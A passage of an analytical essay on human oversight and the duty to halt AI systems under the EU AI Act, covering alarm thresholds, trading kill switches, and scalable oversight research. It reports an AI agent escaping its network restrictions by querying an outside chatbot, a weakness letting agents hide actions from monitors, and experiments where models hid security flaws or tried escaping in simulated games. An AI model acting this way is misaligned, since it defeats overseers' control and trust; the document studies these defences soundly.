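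Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give three fairness-related reasons for human oversight: correcting errors and bias, providing accountability, and bringing in empathy and context. They illustrate empathy with a teacher who learns that a failing student is caring for siblings at home and offers her more time or a different kind of assessment. They think the AI Act only partly achieves these aims, in part because it lacks rules on how organisations should arrange oversight. They also note that Article 14 does not name human autonomy among its aims, although earlier EU ethics guidelines linked autonomy to oversight.

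The absence matters because supporters often defend oversight on grounds of autonomy. Wojdyło traces the duty to respect for human autonomy and regards it as the legislators' decision to put people above machines despite doubts about human abilities. A legislature can coherently make that choice and accept less efficiency. With a dosing program, though, requiring doctors to set the doses themselves would mean 15 more deaths for every 100,000 doses. A legislature that meant to accept those deaths would have to state that much more clearly than Article 14 does.

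Contestability, meaning that people can challenge decisions about them, is a better reason for human oversight in some fields than in others. A benefits claimant can contest a fraud score because she knows her own income and can document it, and her challenge may make the decision more accurate. A chemotherapy patient has no way of knowing that her dose is wrong, and a later challenge can't undo a fatal dose. Green adds that a right to ask for human review afterwards puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or the means to use it.

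The dignity argument for human oversight does not depend on the overseer catching errors. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, argues that courts and agencies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can feel what prison or the loss of benefits would mean. It cites *Morgan v. United States*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the one who hears must be the one who decides. Officials who only collect information for a more authoritative machine would not satisfy this principle.

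The principle is hard to satisfy when the machine is better than the person. If an official would always be wise to follow the system, she can listen to a claimant but has no good reason to let what she hears change the outcome. This objection applies where the decision depends on a single factual question that the system answers better. Most legal decisions involve more than that. A judge who accepts that a program predicts rearrest better than she does must still decide what the defendant deserves, and the defendant can reasonably want to speak to her about it. In the hospital, the doctor should listen to the patient about whether to have chemotherapy at all, but this gives neither of them a reason to change the program's dose.

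Accountability alone is harder to defend as a reason for oversight. Corrêa and colleagues argue that oversight places responsibility on people because AI systems cannot bear legal liability. But a doctor who could not have recognised a fatal dose is a poor choice to hold responsible for it. If her role is to take the blame, she protects the hospital rather than the patients, which is Green's complaint.

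Baum and colleagues propose a fairer way to assign responsibility. They argue that whoever sets an agent's rules in advance should be answerable for what it does, whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. Being answerable here means owing the people affected an account of one's choices. In the hospital example, the managers would be answerable because they bought the dosing program, set its limits and decided which patients it would treat. They could not have recognised the fatal dose either, but they can explain to the family why they chose a program they knew would sometimes kill, and what they did to make such deaths rarer.

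## The duty to halt a system whose outputs the overseer cannot judge

The duty to halt is a legal duty to be able to stop a system, or to stop using it under stated conditions. If a patient dies from a dose that nobody could have recognised as wrong, for example, her family may also ask why the hospital was still using the AI program that day. Anyone can press a stop button, but an overseer who can't tell good outputs from bad ones may have no reason to press it.

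### What a halt requires

Halting a system requires a mechanism that stops it, a person with the authority to use that mechanism, a reason to use it, and a safe state for the system to stop in. The hospital and its supplier can settle most of this in advance. Engineers can test the mechanism, and managers can grant the authority in writing. Designing the safe state takes expertise, but engineers can do this before the system goes into use. Only the reason for halting requires the overseer's judgment while the system is running.

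Suppose an AI agent is moving patient records from an old database to a new one. If it stops partway through a record, it may leave that record split between the two. The engineers can prevent this by making the agent finish or undo the current transfer before it stops. The nurse who presses the stop button doesn't have to know how this works.

In the European Commission's published text of the AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to enable overseers to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Article 26(2) requires the deployer to give overseers authority. Neither provision specifies when an overseer should stop the system.

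Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act comes closest to imposing this duty. Deployers must monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use. If they have reason to consider that using it as instructed may result in its "presenting a risk", they must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

The word "may" makes the duty easy to trigger, but "risk" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. The Act uses the definition in the EU's market surveillance regulation, (EU) 2019/1020, under which a product presents a risk if it could do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. A hospital would therefore not have to suspend its dosing program merely because the program kills 5 patients in 100,000, if that rate was known and acceptable when the hospital bought it. It would have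 to suspend the program if it had reason to think the rate might have become unacceptable. An overseer who can't judge individual doses may still notice evidence of such a change.

The duty to suspend has gaps. After a serious incident, Article 26(5) expressly requires the deployer only to inform the provider and others. The deployer must suspend the system only if the incident also gives it reason to suspect an unacceptable risk, as an unexplained death usually would. *Regulating AI Agents* objects that the monitoring duty amounts to passive observation. A hospital that barely looks at its program's results may never have "reason to consider" that the program poses such a risk, and so may never have to stop using it.

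### How sure the overseer has to be

Suppose that continuing to use a system brings a benefit B if nothing is wrong and does harm L if something is, while stopping brings neither. If p is the probability that something is wrong, continuing is worth (1 − p) × B − p × L on average. This is negative when p is greater than B/(B + L), so the overseer should stop if p is above that threshold.

If B is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 1%, so the overseer should stop the system even when she is almost 99% sure nothing is wrong with it. The AI Act gives no number, but its phrase "may result" fits a threshold like this better than a requirement that harm be more likely than not.

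Before any alarm, the probability of a fault is usually far below the threshold for stopping the system. If a fault occurs on 1 day in 1,000, the odds of a fault on a given day are 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies these odds by how many times more likely it is to sound when there is a fault than when there is none. To raise the probability to a threshold of 1%, this ratio must be about ten. The overseer should then stop the system, although about 99 out of 100 such stops will be unnecessary.

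Hospitals need not welcome every alarm that reaches the threshold. The table compares two alarms over 100,000 days of use across many hospitals, including 100 bad days. Net gain is the harm avoided minus the benefit lost through false stops, in units of B.

| Alarm | Bad days caught | False stops | Share of stops on bad days | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (sounds on 91% of bad days and 9% of good days) | 91 | 8,991 | 1% | 18 |
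| Strict (sounds on 50% of bad days and 0.5% of good days) | 50 | 500 | 9% | 4,450 |

The strict alarm is worth far more than the sensitive one, even though it misses half the bad days. The sensitive alarm catches almost all of them but is barely worth using, because it only just passes the threshold. The alarm's designer should therefore look hard for signs that seldom appear when nothing is wrong.

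Dozens of false alarms in a row may also make staff slow to act on the next one. A manager who judges an overseer by how often her stops turn out to be right will teach her to wait. Her authority under Article 26(2) has little practical effect unless she can be wrong most of the time without being punished for it.

So far, stopping has meant losing only the benefit of continuing. But if the hospital stops the dosing program, doctors have to set the doses, and they make more fatal errors. Over the next 1,000 doses, a sound program would cause 0.05 deaths on average and the doctors 0.2. Suppose the hospital suspects that an update has made the program kill 1 patient in 100, or 10 in 1,000. Stopping a sound program would then cause 0.15 extra deaths, and stopping a faulty one would prevent 9.8. Counting deaths alone, stopping is better when the probability that the program is faulty exceeds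 0.15/(0.15 + 9.8), or about 1.5%.

A milder fault may not justify a halt. Suppose the hospital suspects that the program's death rate has doubled to 10 in 100,000. Even if it is certain, it should keep using the program, because the doctors' rate is 20 and a halt would lead to more deaths. It should still report the fault and demand a repair. Someone has to compare these rates before a fault is suspected, which takes knowledge of the program's record and the doctors' record rather than an opinion about any one dose.

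### Triggers that need no knowledge of the subject

Someone who can't read a scan can still apply a rule for suspending a program based on how many scans it flags. Suppose the program normally flags 4% of the 500 scans it reads each week, or about 20. Chance alone would raise the count to at least 34 less than once in five years, so the hospital could suspend the program whenever the weekly count reaches 34. If a fault doubled the rate to 8%, a technician applying this rule would have about an 86% chance of catching it in the first week.

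The rule is nearly useless against missed cancers. In breast screening, 500 scans might include 3 cancers. A program that suddenly missed all of them would flag about 17 scans instead of 20, which is within normal weekly variation. Counting outputs works well for finding a program that raises too many alarms, but poorly for finding one that has stopped detecting something rare.

Other triggers concern what a system does rather than how often it does it. The nurse in the database example might not know whether the agent is moving records correctly, but she can see that it has tried to send one outside the hospital. Article 26, in the text published by the European Commission, already contains triggers that do not depend on whether the software is accurate. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds missing from the EU's register. Police who use facial recognition on recorded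 footage to search for a suspect must stop at once if a judge or other competent authority refuses permission.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that kill switches may not suit agents, because someone has to specify the triggering events in advance and agents often work in situations that nobody foresaw. This objection is strong against a list of forbidden events but weaker against a list of permitted ones. A rule that the agent may write only to the new database covers every other destination, including those nobody thought of. A list of permitted events will cause more false stops, however, because some unforeseen actions will be harmless or even sensible.

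Overman and Bayati (2025) show in *The Oversight Game* that an overseer can help without understanding the task. In a simulated grid, an agent's preferred route crosses lava. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the overseer either trusts it or intervenes. The overseer does not know the agent's destination, and when she intervenes she picks at random among the steps that avoid the lava. After the agent had learned when to ask and the overseer had learned when to intervene, the agent reached its goal without touching the lava.

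The model assumes that the overseer can see the danger, in this case lava, but a doctor can't see the danger in a fatal dose that looks ordinary. The model also lets the overseer intervene only when the agent asks, so she depends on the agent deferring to her. A trigger outside the agent's control avoids that dependence.

### The kill function in algorithmic trading

EU law has required emergency stops in finance for years. Trading firms use algorithms that buy and sell faster than people can follow, and a faulty one can lose large sums in minutes. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires a firm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Its compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to it.

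The same regulation requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and to count how often an algorithm repeats a strategy. When the count reaches a preset number, the trading system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The system can therefore be stopped without anyone judging whether the algorithm is right about where a share price is going. Human judgment is needed only to decide whether to restart it, when there is more time to think.

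The AI Act does not make halting the default when the overseer cannot judge a system's outputs. Under Article 14(4)(e) the system runs until someone stops it, and Article 26(5) leaves it to the deployer to decide what counts as a reason to stop it. A provider could still build in an automatic cut-off as an oversight measure, and for systems too fast for a person to follow, it is hard to see how else the provider could comply.

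The duty to halt is easier to meet in trading. A trading firm sees its losses in money within seconds, while a hospital may not learn of a missed tumour for two years. The firm also has a clear safe state, which is to cancel unexecuted orders. This is only partly safe, because the firm still owns whatever the algorithm has already bought.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI paused training of its top AI models in September 2026 because an agent bypassed its internet restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was using an offline copy of the web to look for a person described in a blog post. When its searches failed, it tested its network access and found that it could send questions to an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet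 addresses. It sent a test question, received the answer "The capital of France is Paris", and then sent 18 more questions.

An overseer could see that something was wrong without assessing the agent's research. The agent's method was unusual, but it was not supposed to reach the live internet, so any contact with an outside chatbot broke that rule, whatever the chatbot answered.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to a highest-priority alert, which signals a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule helps an overseer who can't judge what the system is doing, because her uncertainty leads to a pause instead of more waiting. The drawbacks are false stops and the computing power needed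 for monitoring, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the amount used by the work being monitored.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. According to Business Standard, the failure led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff took five times as long as it allowed. OpenAI had a good reason to stop within minutes, but the shutdown mechanism failed and it was unclear who should act. A company can test the mechanism and decide who should act beforehand.

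OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. Its safety case, the argument for why training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, which proved false. OpenAI didn't claim that the paused models were misbehaving. A deployer could use the same trigger by listing the assumptions behind its decision to use a system and suspending the system when one fails. A hospital, for example, might list the assumption that the program reads images only from scanners on which the provider tested it.

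OpenAI's pause in training was useful. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that AI agents testing the defences found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, improved its shutdown systems and resumed training on 1 October.

A capable system might also avoid the triggers by hiding its actions, and a boundary helps an overseer only if the system can't cross it unseen. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified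 this.

### Letting experience set the threshold

The thresholds discussed so far depend on someone estimating the probabilities in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method that adjusts an agent's caution according to what goes wrong.

At each step the agent proposes several actions and scores their usefulness. One is a cautious default, such as doing nothing or referring the matter to a person. Several weaker overseers, such as smaller AI models, also score every action. For each action, the method adds up how far each overseer's score differs from that overseer's score for the default. It multiplies the total by a caution level, λ, and subtracts the result from the action's usefulness score. The agent takes the action with the highest remaining score. The overseers only have to score a dangerous action differently from the default,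 without knowing which action is best.

The deployer chooses the rate of harm it will accept, α. After a harmful action, λ rises by η × (1 − α), where η is a fixed step size, and after a harmless one it falls by η × α. If α is 5%, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. If the average rate of harm stayed above α, λ would keep rising. But λ can't rise forever, because above a certain level the agent always chooses the default, which by assumption does no harm. The long-run average rate of harm therefore can't exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets.

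Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes with different amounts of effort. In half the cases, on average, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten overseers, all instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, saw each fix and four random files from the project. The minimal fix was the default.

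| Rule for choosing a fix | Fixes with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, accepting 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, accepting 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weaker models kept the rate of sabotage close to the target, which is impressive given how little they could see. But at the 5% setting, the user accepts 15 sabotaged fixes to solve about 7 more problems out of 300, and most people would rather have the minimal fix.

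Overman and Bayati acknowledge two limitations that matter especially for a hospital. First, their method controls a long-run average, so it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. If the dosing program had a target of 5 deaths per 100,000 doses, λ would rise only after a patient had died, and about 20,000 safe doses would then cancel the increase. Second, the method must eventually learn which actions did harm. If the hospital never finds out that a cleared scan contained a tumour, the program becomes steadily less cautious when it should become more cautious.

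### When stopping is dangerous

A harmless default is easy to find in software, where the user can keep the old code, but it may not exist elsewhere. A self-driving car that stops in the fast lane, for example, has halted but is not in a safe state. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly notes that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier condition, is impossible after an irreversible action.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate with each other, told the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the automatic instruction, but the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.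 They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board both aircraft.

The Russian crew put the controller's judgment above a machine's warning, as many people would want a human overseer to do. But the controller was working alone at two workstations and didn't know what the automatic systems had advised, and those systems had better information than he did. His instruction might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The collision happened because the Russian crew overrode a coordinated system while the Boeing's crew still relied on it.

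Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that the international rules on the aircraft collision-avoidance system were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators later made it clear that pilots must follow the system's automatic instruction even if a controller tells them otherwise. Because the rule settles this in advance, pilots do not have to work out in thirty seconds whether the system or the controller is right, which few could do.

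The AI Act leaves room for such a rule, since Article 14(4) applies only "as appropriate and proportionate" and clause (e) provides for a halt in a safe state. A provider might reasonably let a crew switch off a collision-avoidance system before a flight but not encourage them to overrule it in the last half-minute before a possible collision. If a system works with others, its designers have to plan for what the others will do when it stops.

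The hospital also has to keep its fallback in working order. If doctors lose practice at setting doses and the death rate under their care doubles to 40 in 100,000, an unnecessary halt causes more than twice as many deaths, and the threshold for the suspected faulty update rises from about 1.5% to 3.5%. Eventually the hospital might keep using a program it had good reason to distrust because nobody there could do the work without it.

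### When the duty becomes a formality

Suppose the dosing program's errors cross no boundary and look like ordinary doses, and an update raises deaths from those errors from 5 to 50 per 100,000 doses. The hospital can then use only the number of deaths to decide when to suspend the program. A hospital that gives 5,000 doses a quarter would expect 0.25 deaths from the errors in a normal quarter and 2.5 after the update. If it suspends the program at three deaths in a quarter, it will almost never do so by mistake, but it has only about a 46% chance of stopping the faulty version in the first quarter. By the time it does, at least three patients will have died, and the hospital must also have recognised that the doses killed them, which is difficult when patients are already seriously ill.

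Here the duty to halt gives patients little protection. The hospital's overseer has the means and authority to stop the system, but the evidence reaches her too late to save most of them. The provider could detect the problem sooner. If it collected reports from 50 hospitals of the same size, it would expect about one death a week normally and nearly ten after the update, and it could warn all the hospitals within a week or two.

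The duty to halt remains meaningful where the overseer can observe signs of a fault before most of the harm is done, and where the hospital can manage without the system for a while. Such signs include a tenfold overdose, a sudden change in the flagging rate and a message to an outside server. The overseer doesn't need to be as capable as the system to act on them, provided that someone has set the limit for stopping it beforehand and accepts that most stops will be false alarms.

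A hospital can check part of this at little risk. It can trip the alarm on a test copy of the program and time how long staff take to shut it down. Such a drill would have exposed the failure that delayed OpenAI by two and a half hours. On the same day, the hospital's doctors can set doses on paper while the real program treats the patients. If the doctors' doses are much worse than the hospital assumed, its threshold for stopping the program is wrong.

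## Scalable oversight: how AI researchers approach the same problem

A hospital can stop a program without judging its outputs, but when there is no sign of trouble it still has to decide whether to trust them. AI researchers face this problem earlier, during training, because someone or something has to score the system's work. Scalable oversight methods aim to make those scores reliable even when the system is better at the task than its supervisor.

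### From too little time to too little ability

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes scalable oversight as the problem of training an AI system when thorough checks of its work take too long to do often. In its example, the owner of an office-cleaning robot wants an office that would still please her after a few hours of close inspection, but she can't spend hours on each of the robot's practice runs. The robot therefore learns from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and may earn the same reward for hiding a mess under the rug as for cleaning it up.

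*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed giving the robot the owner's detailed evaluation on only a small share of runs and letting it learn which easily observed signals predict that evaluation. The robot then no longer benefits from hiding a mess, because an inspection would reveal it. In this example, the owner can always tell whether the office is clean if she has time to look.

Researchers soon turned to cases where supervisors would fail even with plenty of time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described some tasks, such as managing the security of a large computer network, as "beyond human scale". One person cannot do such a task or take in enough information to judge how well an AI agent does it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argued that for very capable systems the issue shifts from human effort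 to safety, since people may be unable to tell whether a system is deceiving them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand".

The older meaning is still used alongside the newer one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defined scalable oversight as supervising models effectively "given limited resources and bandwidth". *AI Alignment* (2023) attributed the problem to both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people evaluate.

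A lack of staff time and a lack of ability call for different remedies. Hiring more pharmacists would help a hospital if each could recognise any wrong dose given an hour per patient, but not if they would still approve a fatal dose after a week of study.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues proposed building up a training signal from questions small enough for a person to answer. Suppose a person wants an agent that can name the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, and the agent starts out knowing nothing.

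1. She answers simple questions herself, and the agent learns to give the same answers.
2. For a harder question, she writes several smaller ones, gives them to copies of the agent and combines their answers.
3. The agent trains on her combined answer until it can produce such answers in one go.
4. She repeats the process with the improved agent, whose copies can now handle harder parts.

In each round, the person and several copies of the agent should do slightly better together than the agent does alone, so the agent always has something to learn from. She has to be good at splitting questions and combining the answers, but she never has to judge an answer to the whole question. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits and combines.

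In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. The agent learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, and the researchers acknowledged that the experiments provided no evidence on whether people can split real tasks this way.

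Errors may also accumulate. If she splits every question into three, five times over, the final answer depends on 243 small ones. If each is right 99% of the time and a single mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only about 9% of the time. Real tasks may tolerate some mistakes, but the evidence on people splitting up questions is discouraging. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they varied widely on individual steps and their combined verdict was unreliable.

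### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) begins with a simpler arrangement. A person gives feedback on an agent's results, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict that feedback. The agent then trains to earn a high score from the reward model, so the person doesn't have to assess every attempt.

In the recursive version, agents that a person has already trained help her assess the next one. For example, a lawyer could first train an agent to check quotations against a statute book, a task she can easily assess. That agent could help her assess a second one that drafts legal advice, and both could help her assess a third that plans a whole lawsuit.

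Reward modelling assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues say that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, because the answer contains almost nothing to evaluate. The clinician has this problem when a program marks a scan as clear. Leike and colleagues think the assumption holds if the user also asks for an explanation, but an explanation helps the clinician only if she can test its claims.

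Training on human feedback can also change which errors are left for an overseer to find. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that an agent can learn to exploit the limits of human oversight. Even without exploitation, training can leave a larger share of errors that overseers can't recognise. For example, a dosing program might make 100 errors, 80 of which doctors can recognise. If training on the doctors' feedback removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20, the program is much safer, with 28 errors instead of 100. But a doctor overseeing it can now recognise only 8 of the 28, or 29%, down from 80%.

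### Critiques written by AI

A supervisor may recognise a fault once it is pointed out, even if she would not have found it herself. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to write criticisms of summaries. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in deliberately misleading summaries written by other people. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but their own summaries were harder to criticise. The researchers also suspected that even large models had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their criticisms.

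McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained AI critics mainly to review computer code. When the code contained naturally occurring errors by an AI model, evaluators preferred the AI's critique to a human's in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Human reviewers could do useful work without finding the bugs themselves, since they could test an alleged bug by running the code.

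*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics with AI judges instead of people. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. A single critique gave the judge almost all the benefit of a longer exchange, so the method needs less computation.

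The critic helped in three of the five model pairings that Elasky and colleagues tried. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had commented. The researchers caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, the failure resembles automation bias, except that the judge relied on the critic instead of the system under review. A hospital that gives a clinician an AI critic would need to test whether she checks the critic's objections.

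### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Amplification and critiques give the supervisor more help, while weak-to-strong training leaves her judgments as they are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tests whether a more capable system can learn from those judgments despite their errors. Researchers simulate this with two AI models. The weaker one, standing in for people, labels a set of examples and gets some wrong, and the stronger one trains on those labels. If the stronger model already has most of the relevant ability, the labels may be enough to show it which task to do, and it need not copy the mistakes.

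A weak labeller's mistakes are more likely to mislead a stronger model trained on its labels when they follow a pattern. If the labeller gets 100 of 1,000 scans wrong at random, the stronger model could still learn what a tumour looks like. If those 100 scans are all of patients who have had chest surgery, the stronger model can learn the mistake as a rule.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The main limits are the quality of the weak model and the objective that the strong model trains on. With too much training, the strong model starts to fit the weak model's errors. Where the models predict quantities, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the strong model outperforms the weak one by at least as much as the two disagree. If a hospital trains a program on its clinicians' readings and the program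 then disagrees with them, the disagreement may be the improvement the hospital wanted or a new fault, and the clinicians are badly placed to tell which.

### Sandwiching

To test these methods, researchers need a way to score supervisors who cannot judge the answers themselves. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing tasks at which an AI model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so that its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts. When they are satisfied, the experts judge how well they did. Bowman and colleagues use Cotra's example of non-clinicians who try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature.

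In 2022 they ran a simplified version in which people could only chat with the model and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers school, university and professional subjects. Another had five minutes for each question from QuALITY, a test about stories of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
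| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, whereas the opposite usually happened in the experiments where AI outperformed people. The participants' methods may explain part of this. Some asked about each option separately and restarted the conversation each time to expose inconsistencies. Others asked for a quotation from the story and checked it against the text. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, but accuracy hardly improved between the first and second half of the test, so learning from this feedback probably contributed little.

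The results cover only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth from each group who scored far above the others without help and beat the model. The exclusion kept the test true to its design but may have made the method look more effective than it is. The most worrying result for an overseer is that even when a group's combined answer carried the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they knew too little to check them.

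### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chance of success changes as its opponent becomes more capable. They had AI models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11. They then fitted lines relating skill in each game to general capability, measured with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

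| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success, 400 points behind in general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI systems is arguing for the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

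The figure for debate looks much better than it is, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. Capability also affects the games differently. In Wargames, greater capability helped overseers but hardly helped their opponents. In Backdoor Code, it helped attackers more than reviewers, mainly because more of the attackers' malicious code worked, not because they hid it better.

These percentages already assume the best use of recursive oversight, in which one AI system checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every link has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the links' chances. Whether a chain helps depends on whether the game favours the overseer. Suppose an overseer would beat an equally capable opponent 99% of the time, an advantage of 800 points, and skill in the game rises point for point with general capability.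 Against an opponent 800 points more capable, it would win half the time. Four steps of 200 points each would cover the same gap, with a success rate of about 97% at each link and 88% overall.

In a game that favours neither side, splitting oversight into a chain of steps lowers the chance of success. Under the same formula, one step of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time individually and only 6% of the time together. Engels and colleagues found that the best number of steps rises with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and a single step is better for larger ones.

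The exact figures deserve little weight. In the Backdoor Code games the models played, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers, so the 10% estimate must come from extending the fitted lines beyond those games. The models were also instructed to deceive, and the calculation assumes that the links in the chain fail independently. If successive weak overseers are fooled in the same way, or one of them passes a model that should not be trusted to check others, the rest of the chain offers little protection. However, a dosing program that makes mistakes without trying to deceive may be easier to oversee than an opponent trying to win.

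The direction of the results is more certain, and it matches what developers assume. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect supervision to become harder as the capability gap widens, especially at machine speed. For sufficiently powerful systems, they therefore plan to use AI for oversight rather than rely on people alone. They also include monitoring and access controls in case training fails to align the system.

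### A training signal and a legal duty

Oversight serves different purposes in the research and in the law. Zhang and colleagues point out that much of the research uses oversight to produce training signals, whereas a person using a finished system has to accept or reject a single answer. Training can tolerate a good deal of error, so a system may still be excellent if 5% of its training labels are wrong. But if a hospital's overseer approves 5% of dangerous doses, each of those doses reaches a patient, whose family will ask about that dose rather than the average.

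Responsibility also differs. A research team can use a smaller model or a panel of paid reviewers as the overseer and replace it if it performs badly. Under the AI Act, the overseer must be a person whom the deployer assigns to a particular system, though the law may let that person use some help from AI. Researchers also prepare for a danger that Article 14 does not mention. Shah and colleagues, for example, consider systems that give confident wrong answers that survive human scrutiny, even though the system has information showing that the answers are wrong.

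A hospital also can't buy scalable oversight as an established product. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production, though less formal versions are in use. They quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says staff have "really no choice" but to ask a second copy of the company's model to read what the first one produced. That may catch many mistakes, but two copies of one model are likely to miss some of the same ones.

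Sandwiching is the part of this research that a regulator could use most directly. Suppose a hospital wants general clinicians to oversee its scan-reading program with the help of an AI critic. An authority could collect old scans with known outcomes and compare four sets of readings: the clinicians alone, the program alone, the clinicians with the program and the critic, and specialist radiologists. If the assisted clinicians came close to the specialists' accuracy and made fewer harmful errors than the program alone, the hospital would have evidence that its oversight reduces risk. The authority should test more than four people, keep unusually good performers in the results, withhold the answers until the end and count confident mistakes separately. Such a test would include the program's own mistakes, unlike the Spanish regulator's exercises, which use planted errors.

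Once the program is better than the specialists, expert level is too low a target. On GPQA, for example, the leading model of 2026 far outscores the experts, so an overseer who brought its answers to expert level would make them worse. An authority can still score overseers if it learns the truth another way, as Bowman and colleagues did with answer keys. Later diagnoses of interval cancers, for example, show which scans the overseers should have questioned.

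The method stops working when no expert or outcome can show whether an answer is right, as with a proof that nobody can check or a prediction that nobody can test. The assisted overseers may all agree with the system, but nobody can tell whether they are right. Bowman and colleagues hope that success on sandwiched tasks will give people enough confidence in a method to use it without experts. An authority that accepted this would be using results from tasks experts can score to approve oversight of tasks they can't. Estimates by Engels and colleagues suggest that oversight is likely to succeed less often on those tasks.

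## Adversarial legal procedure as the model for AI debate

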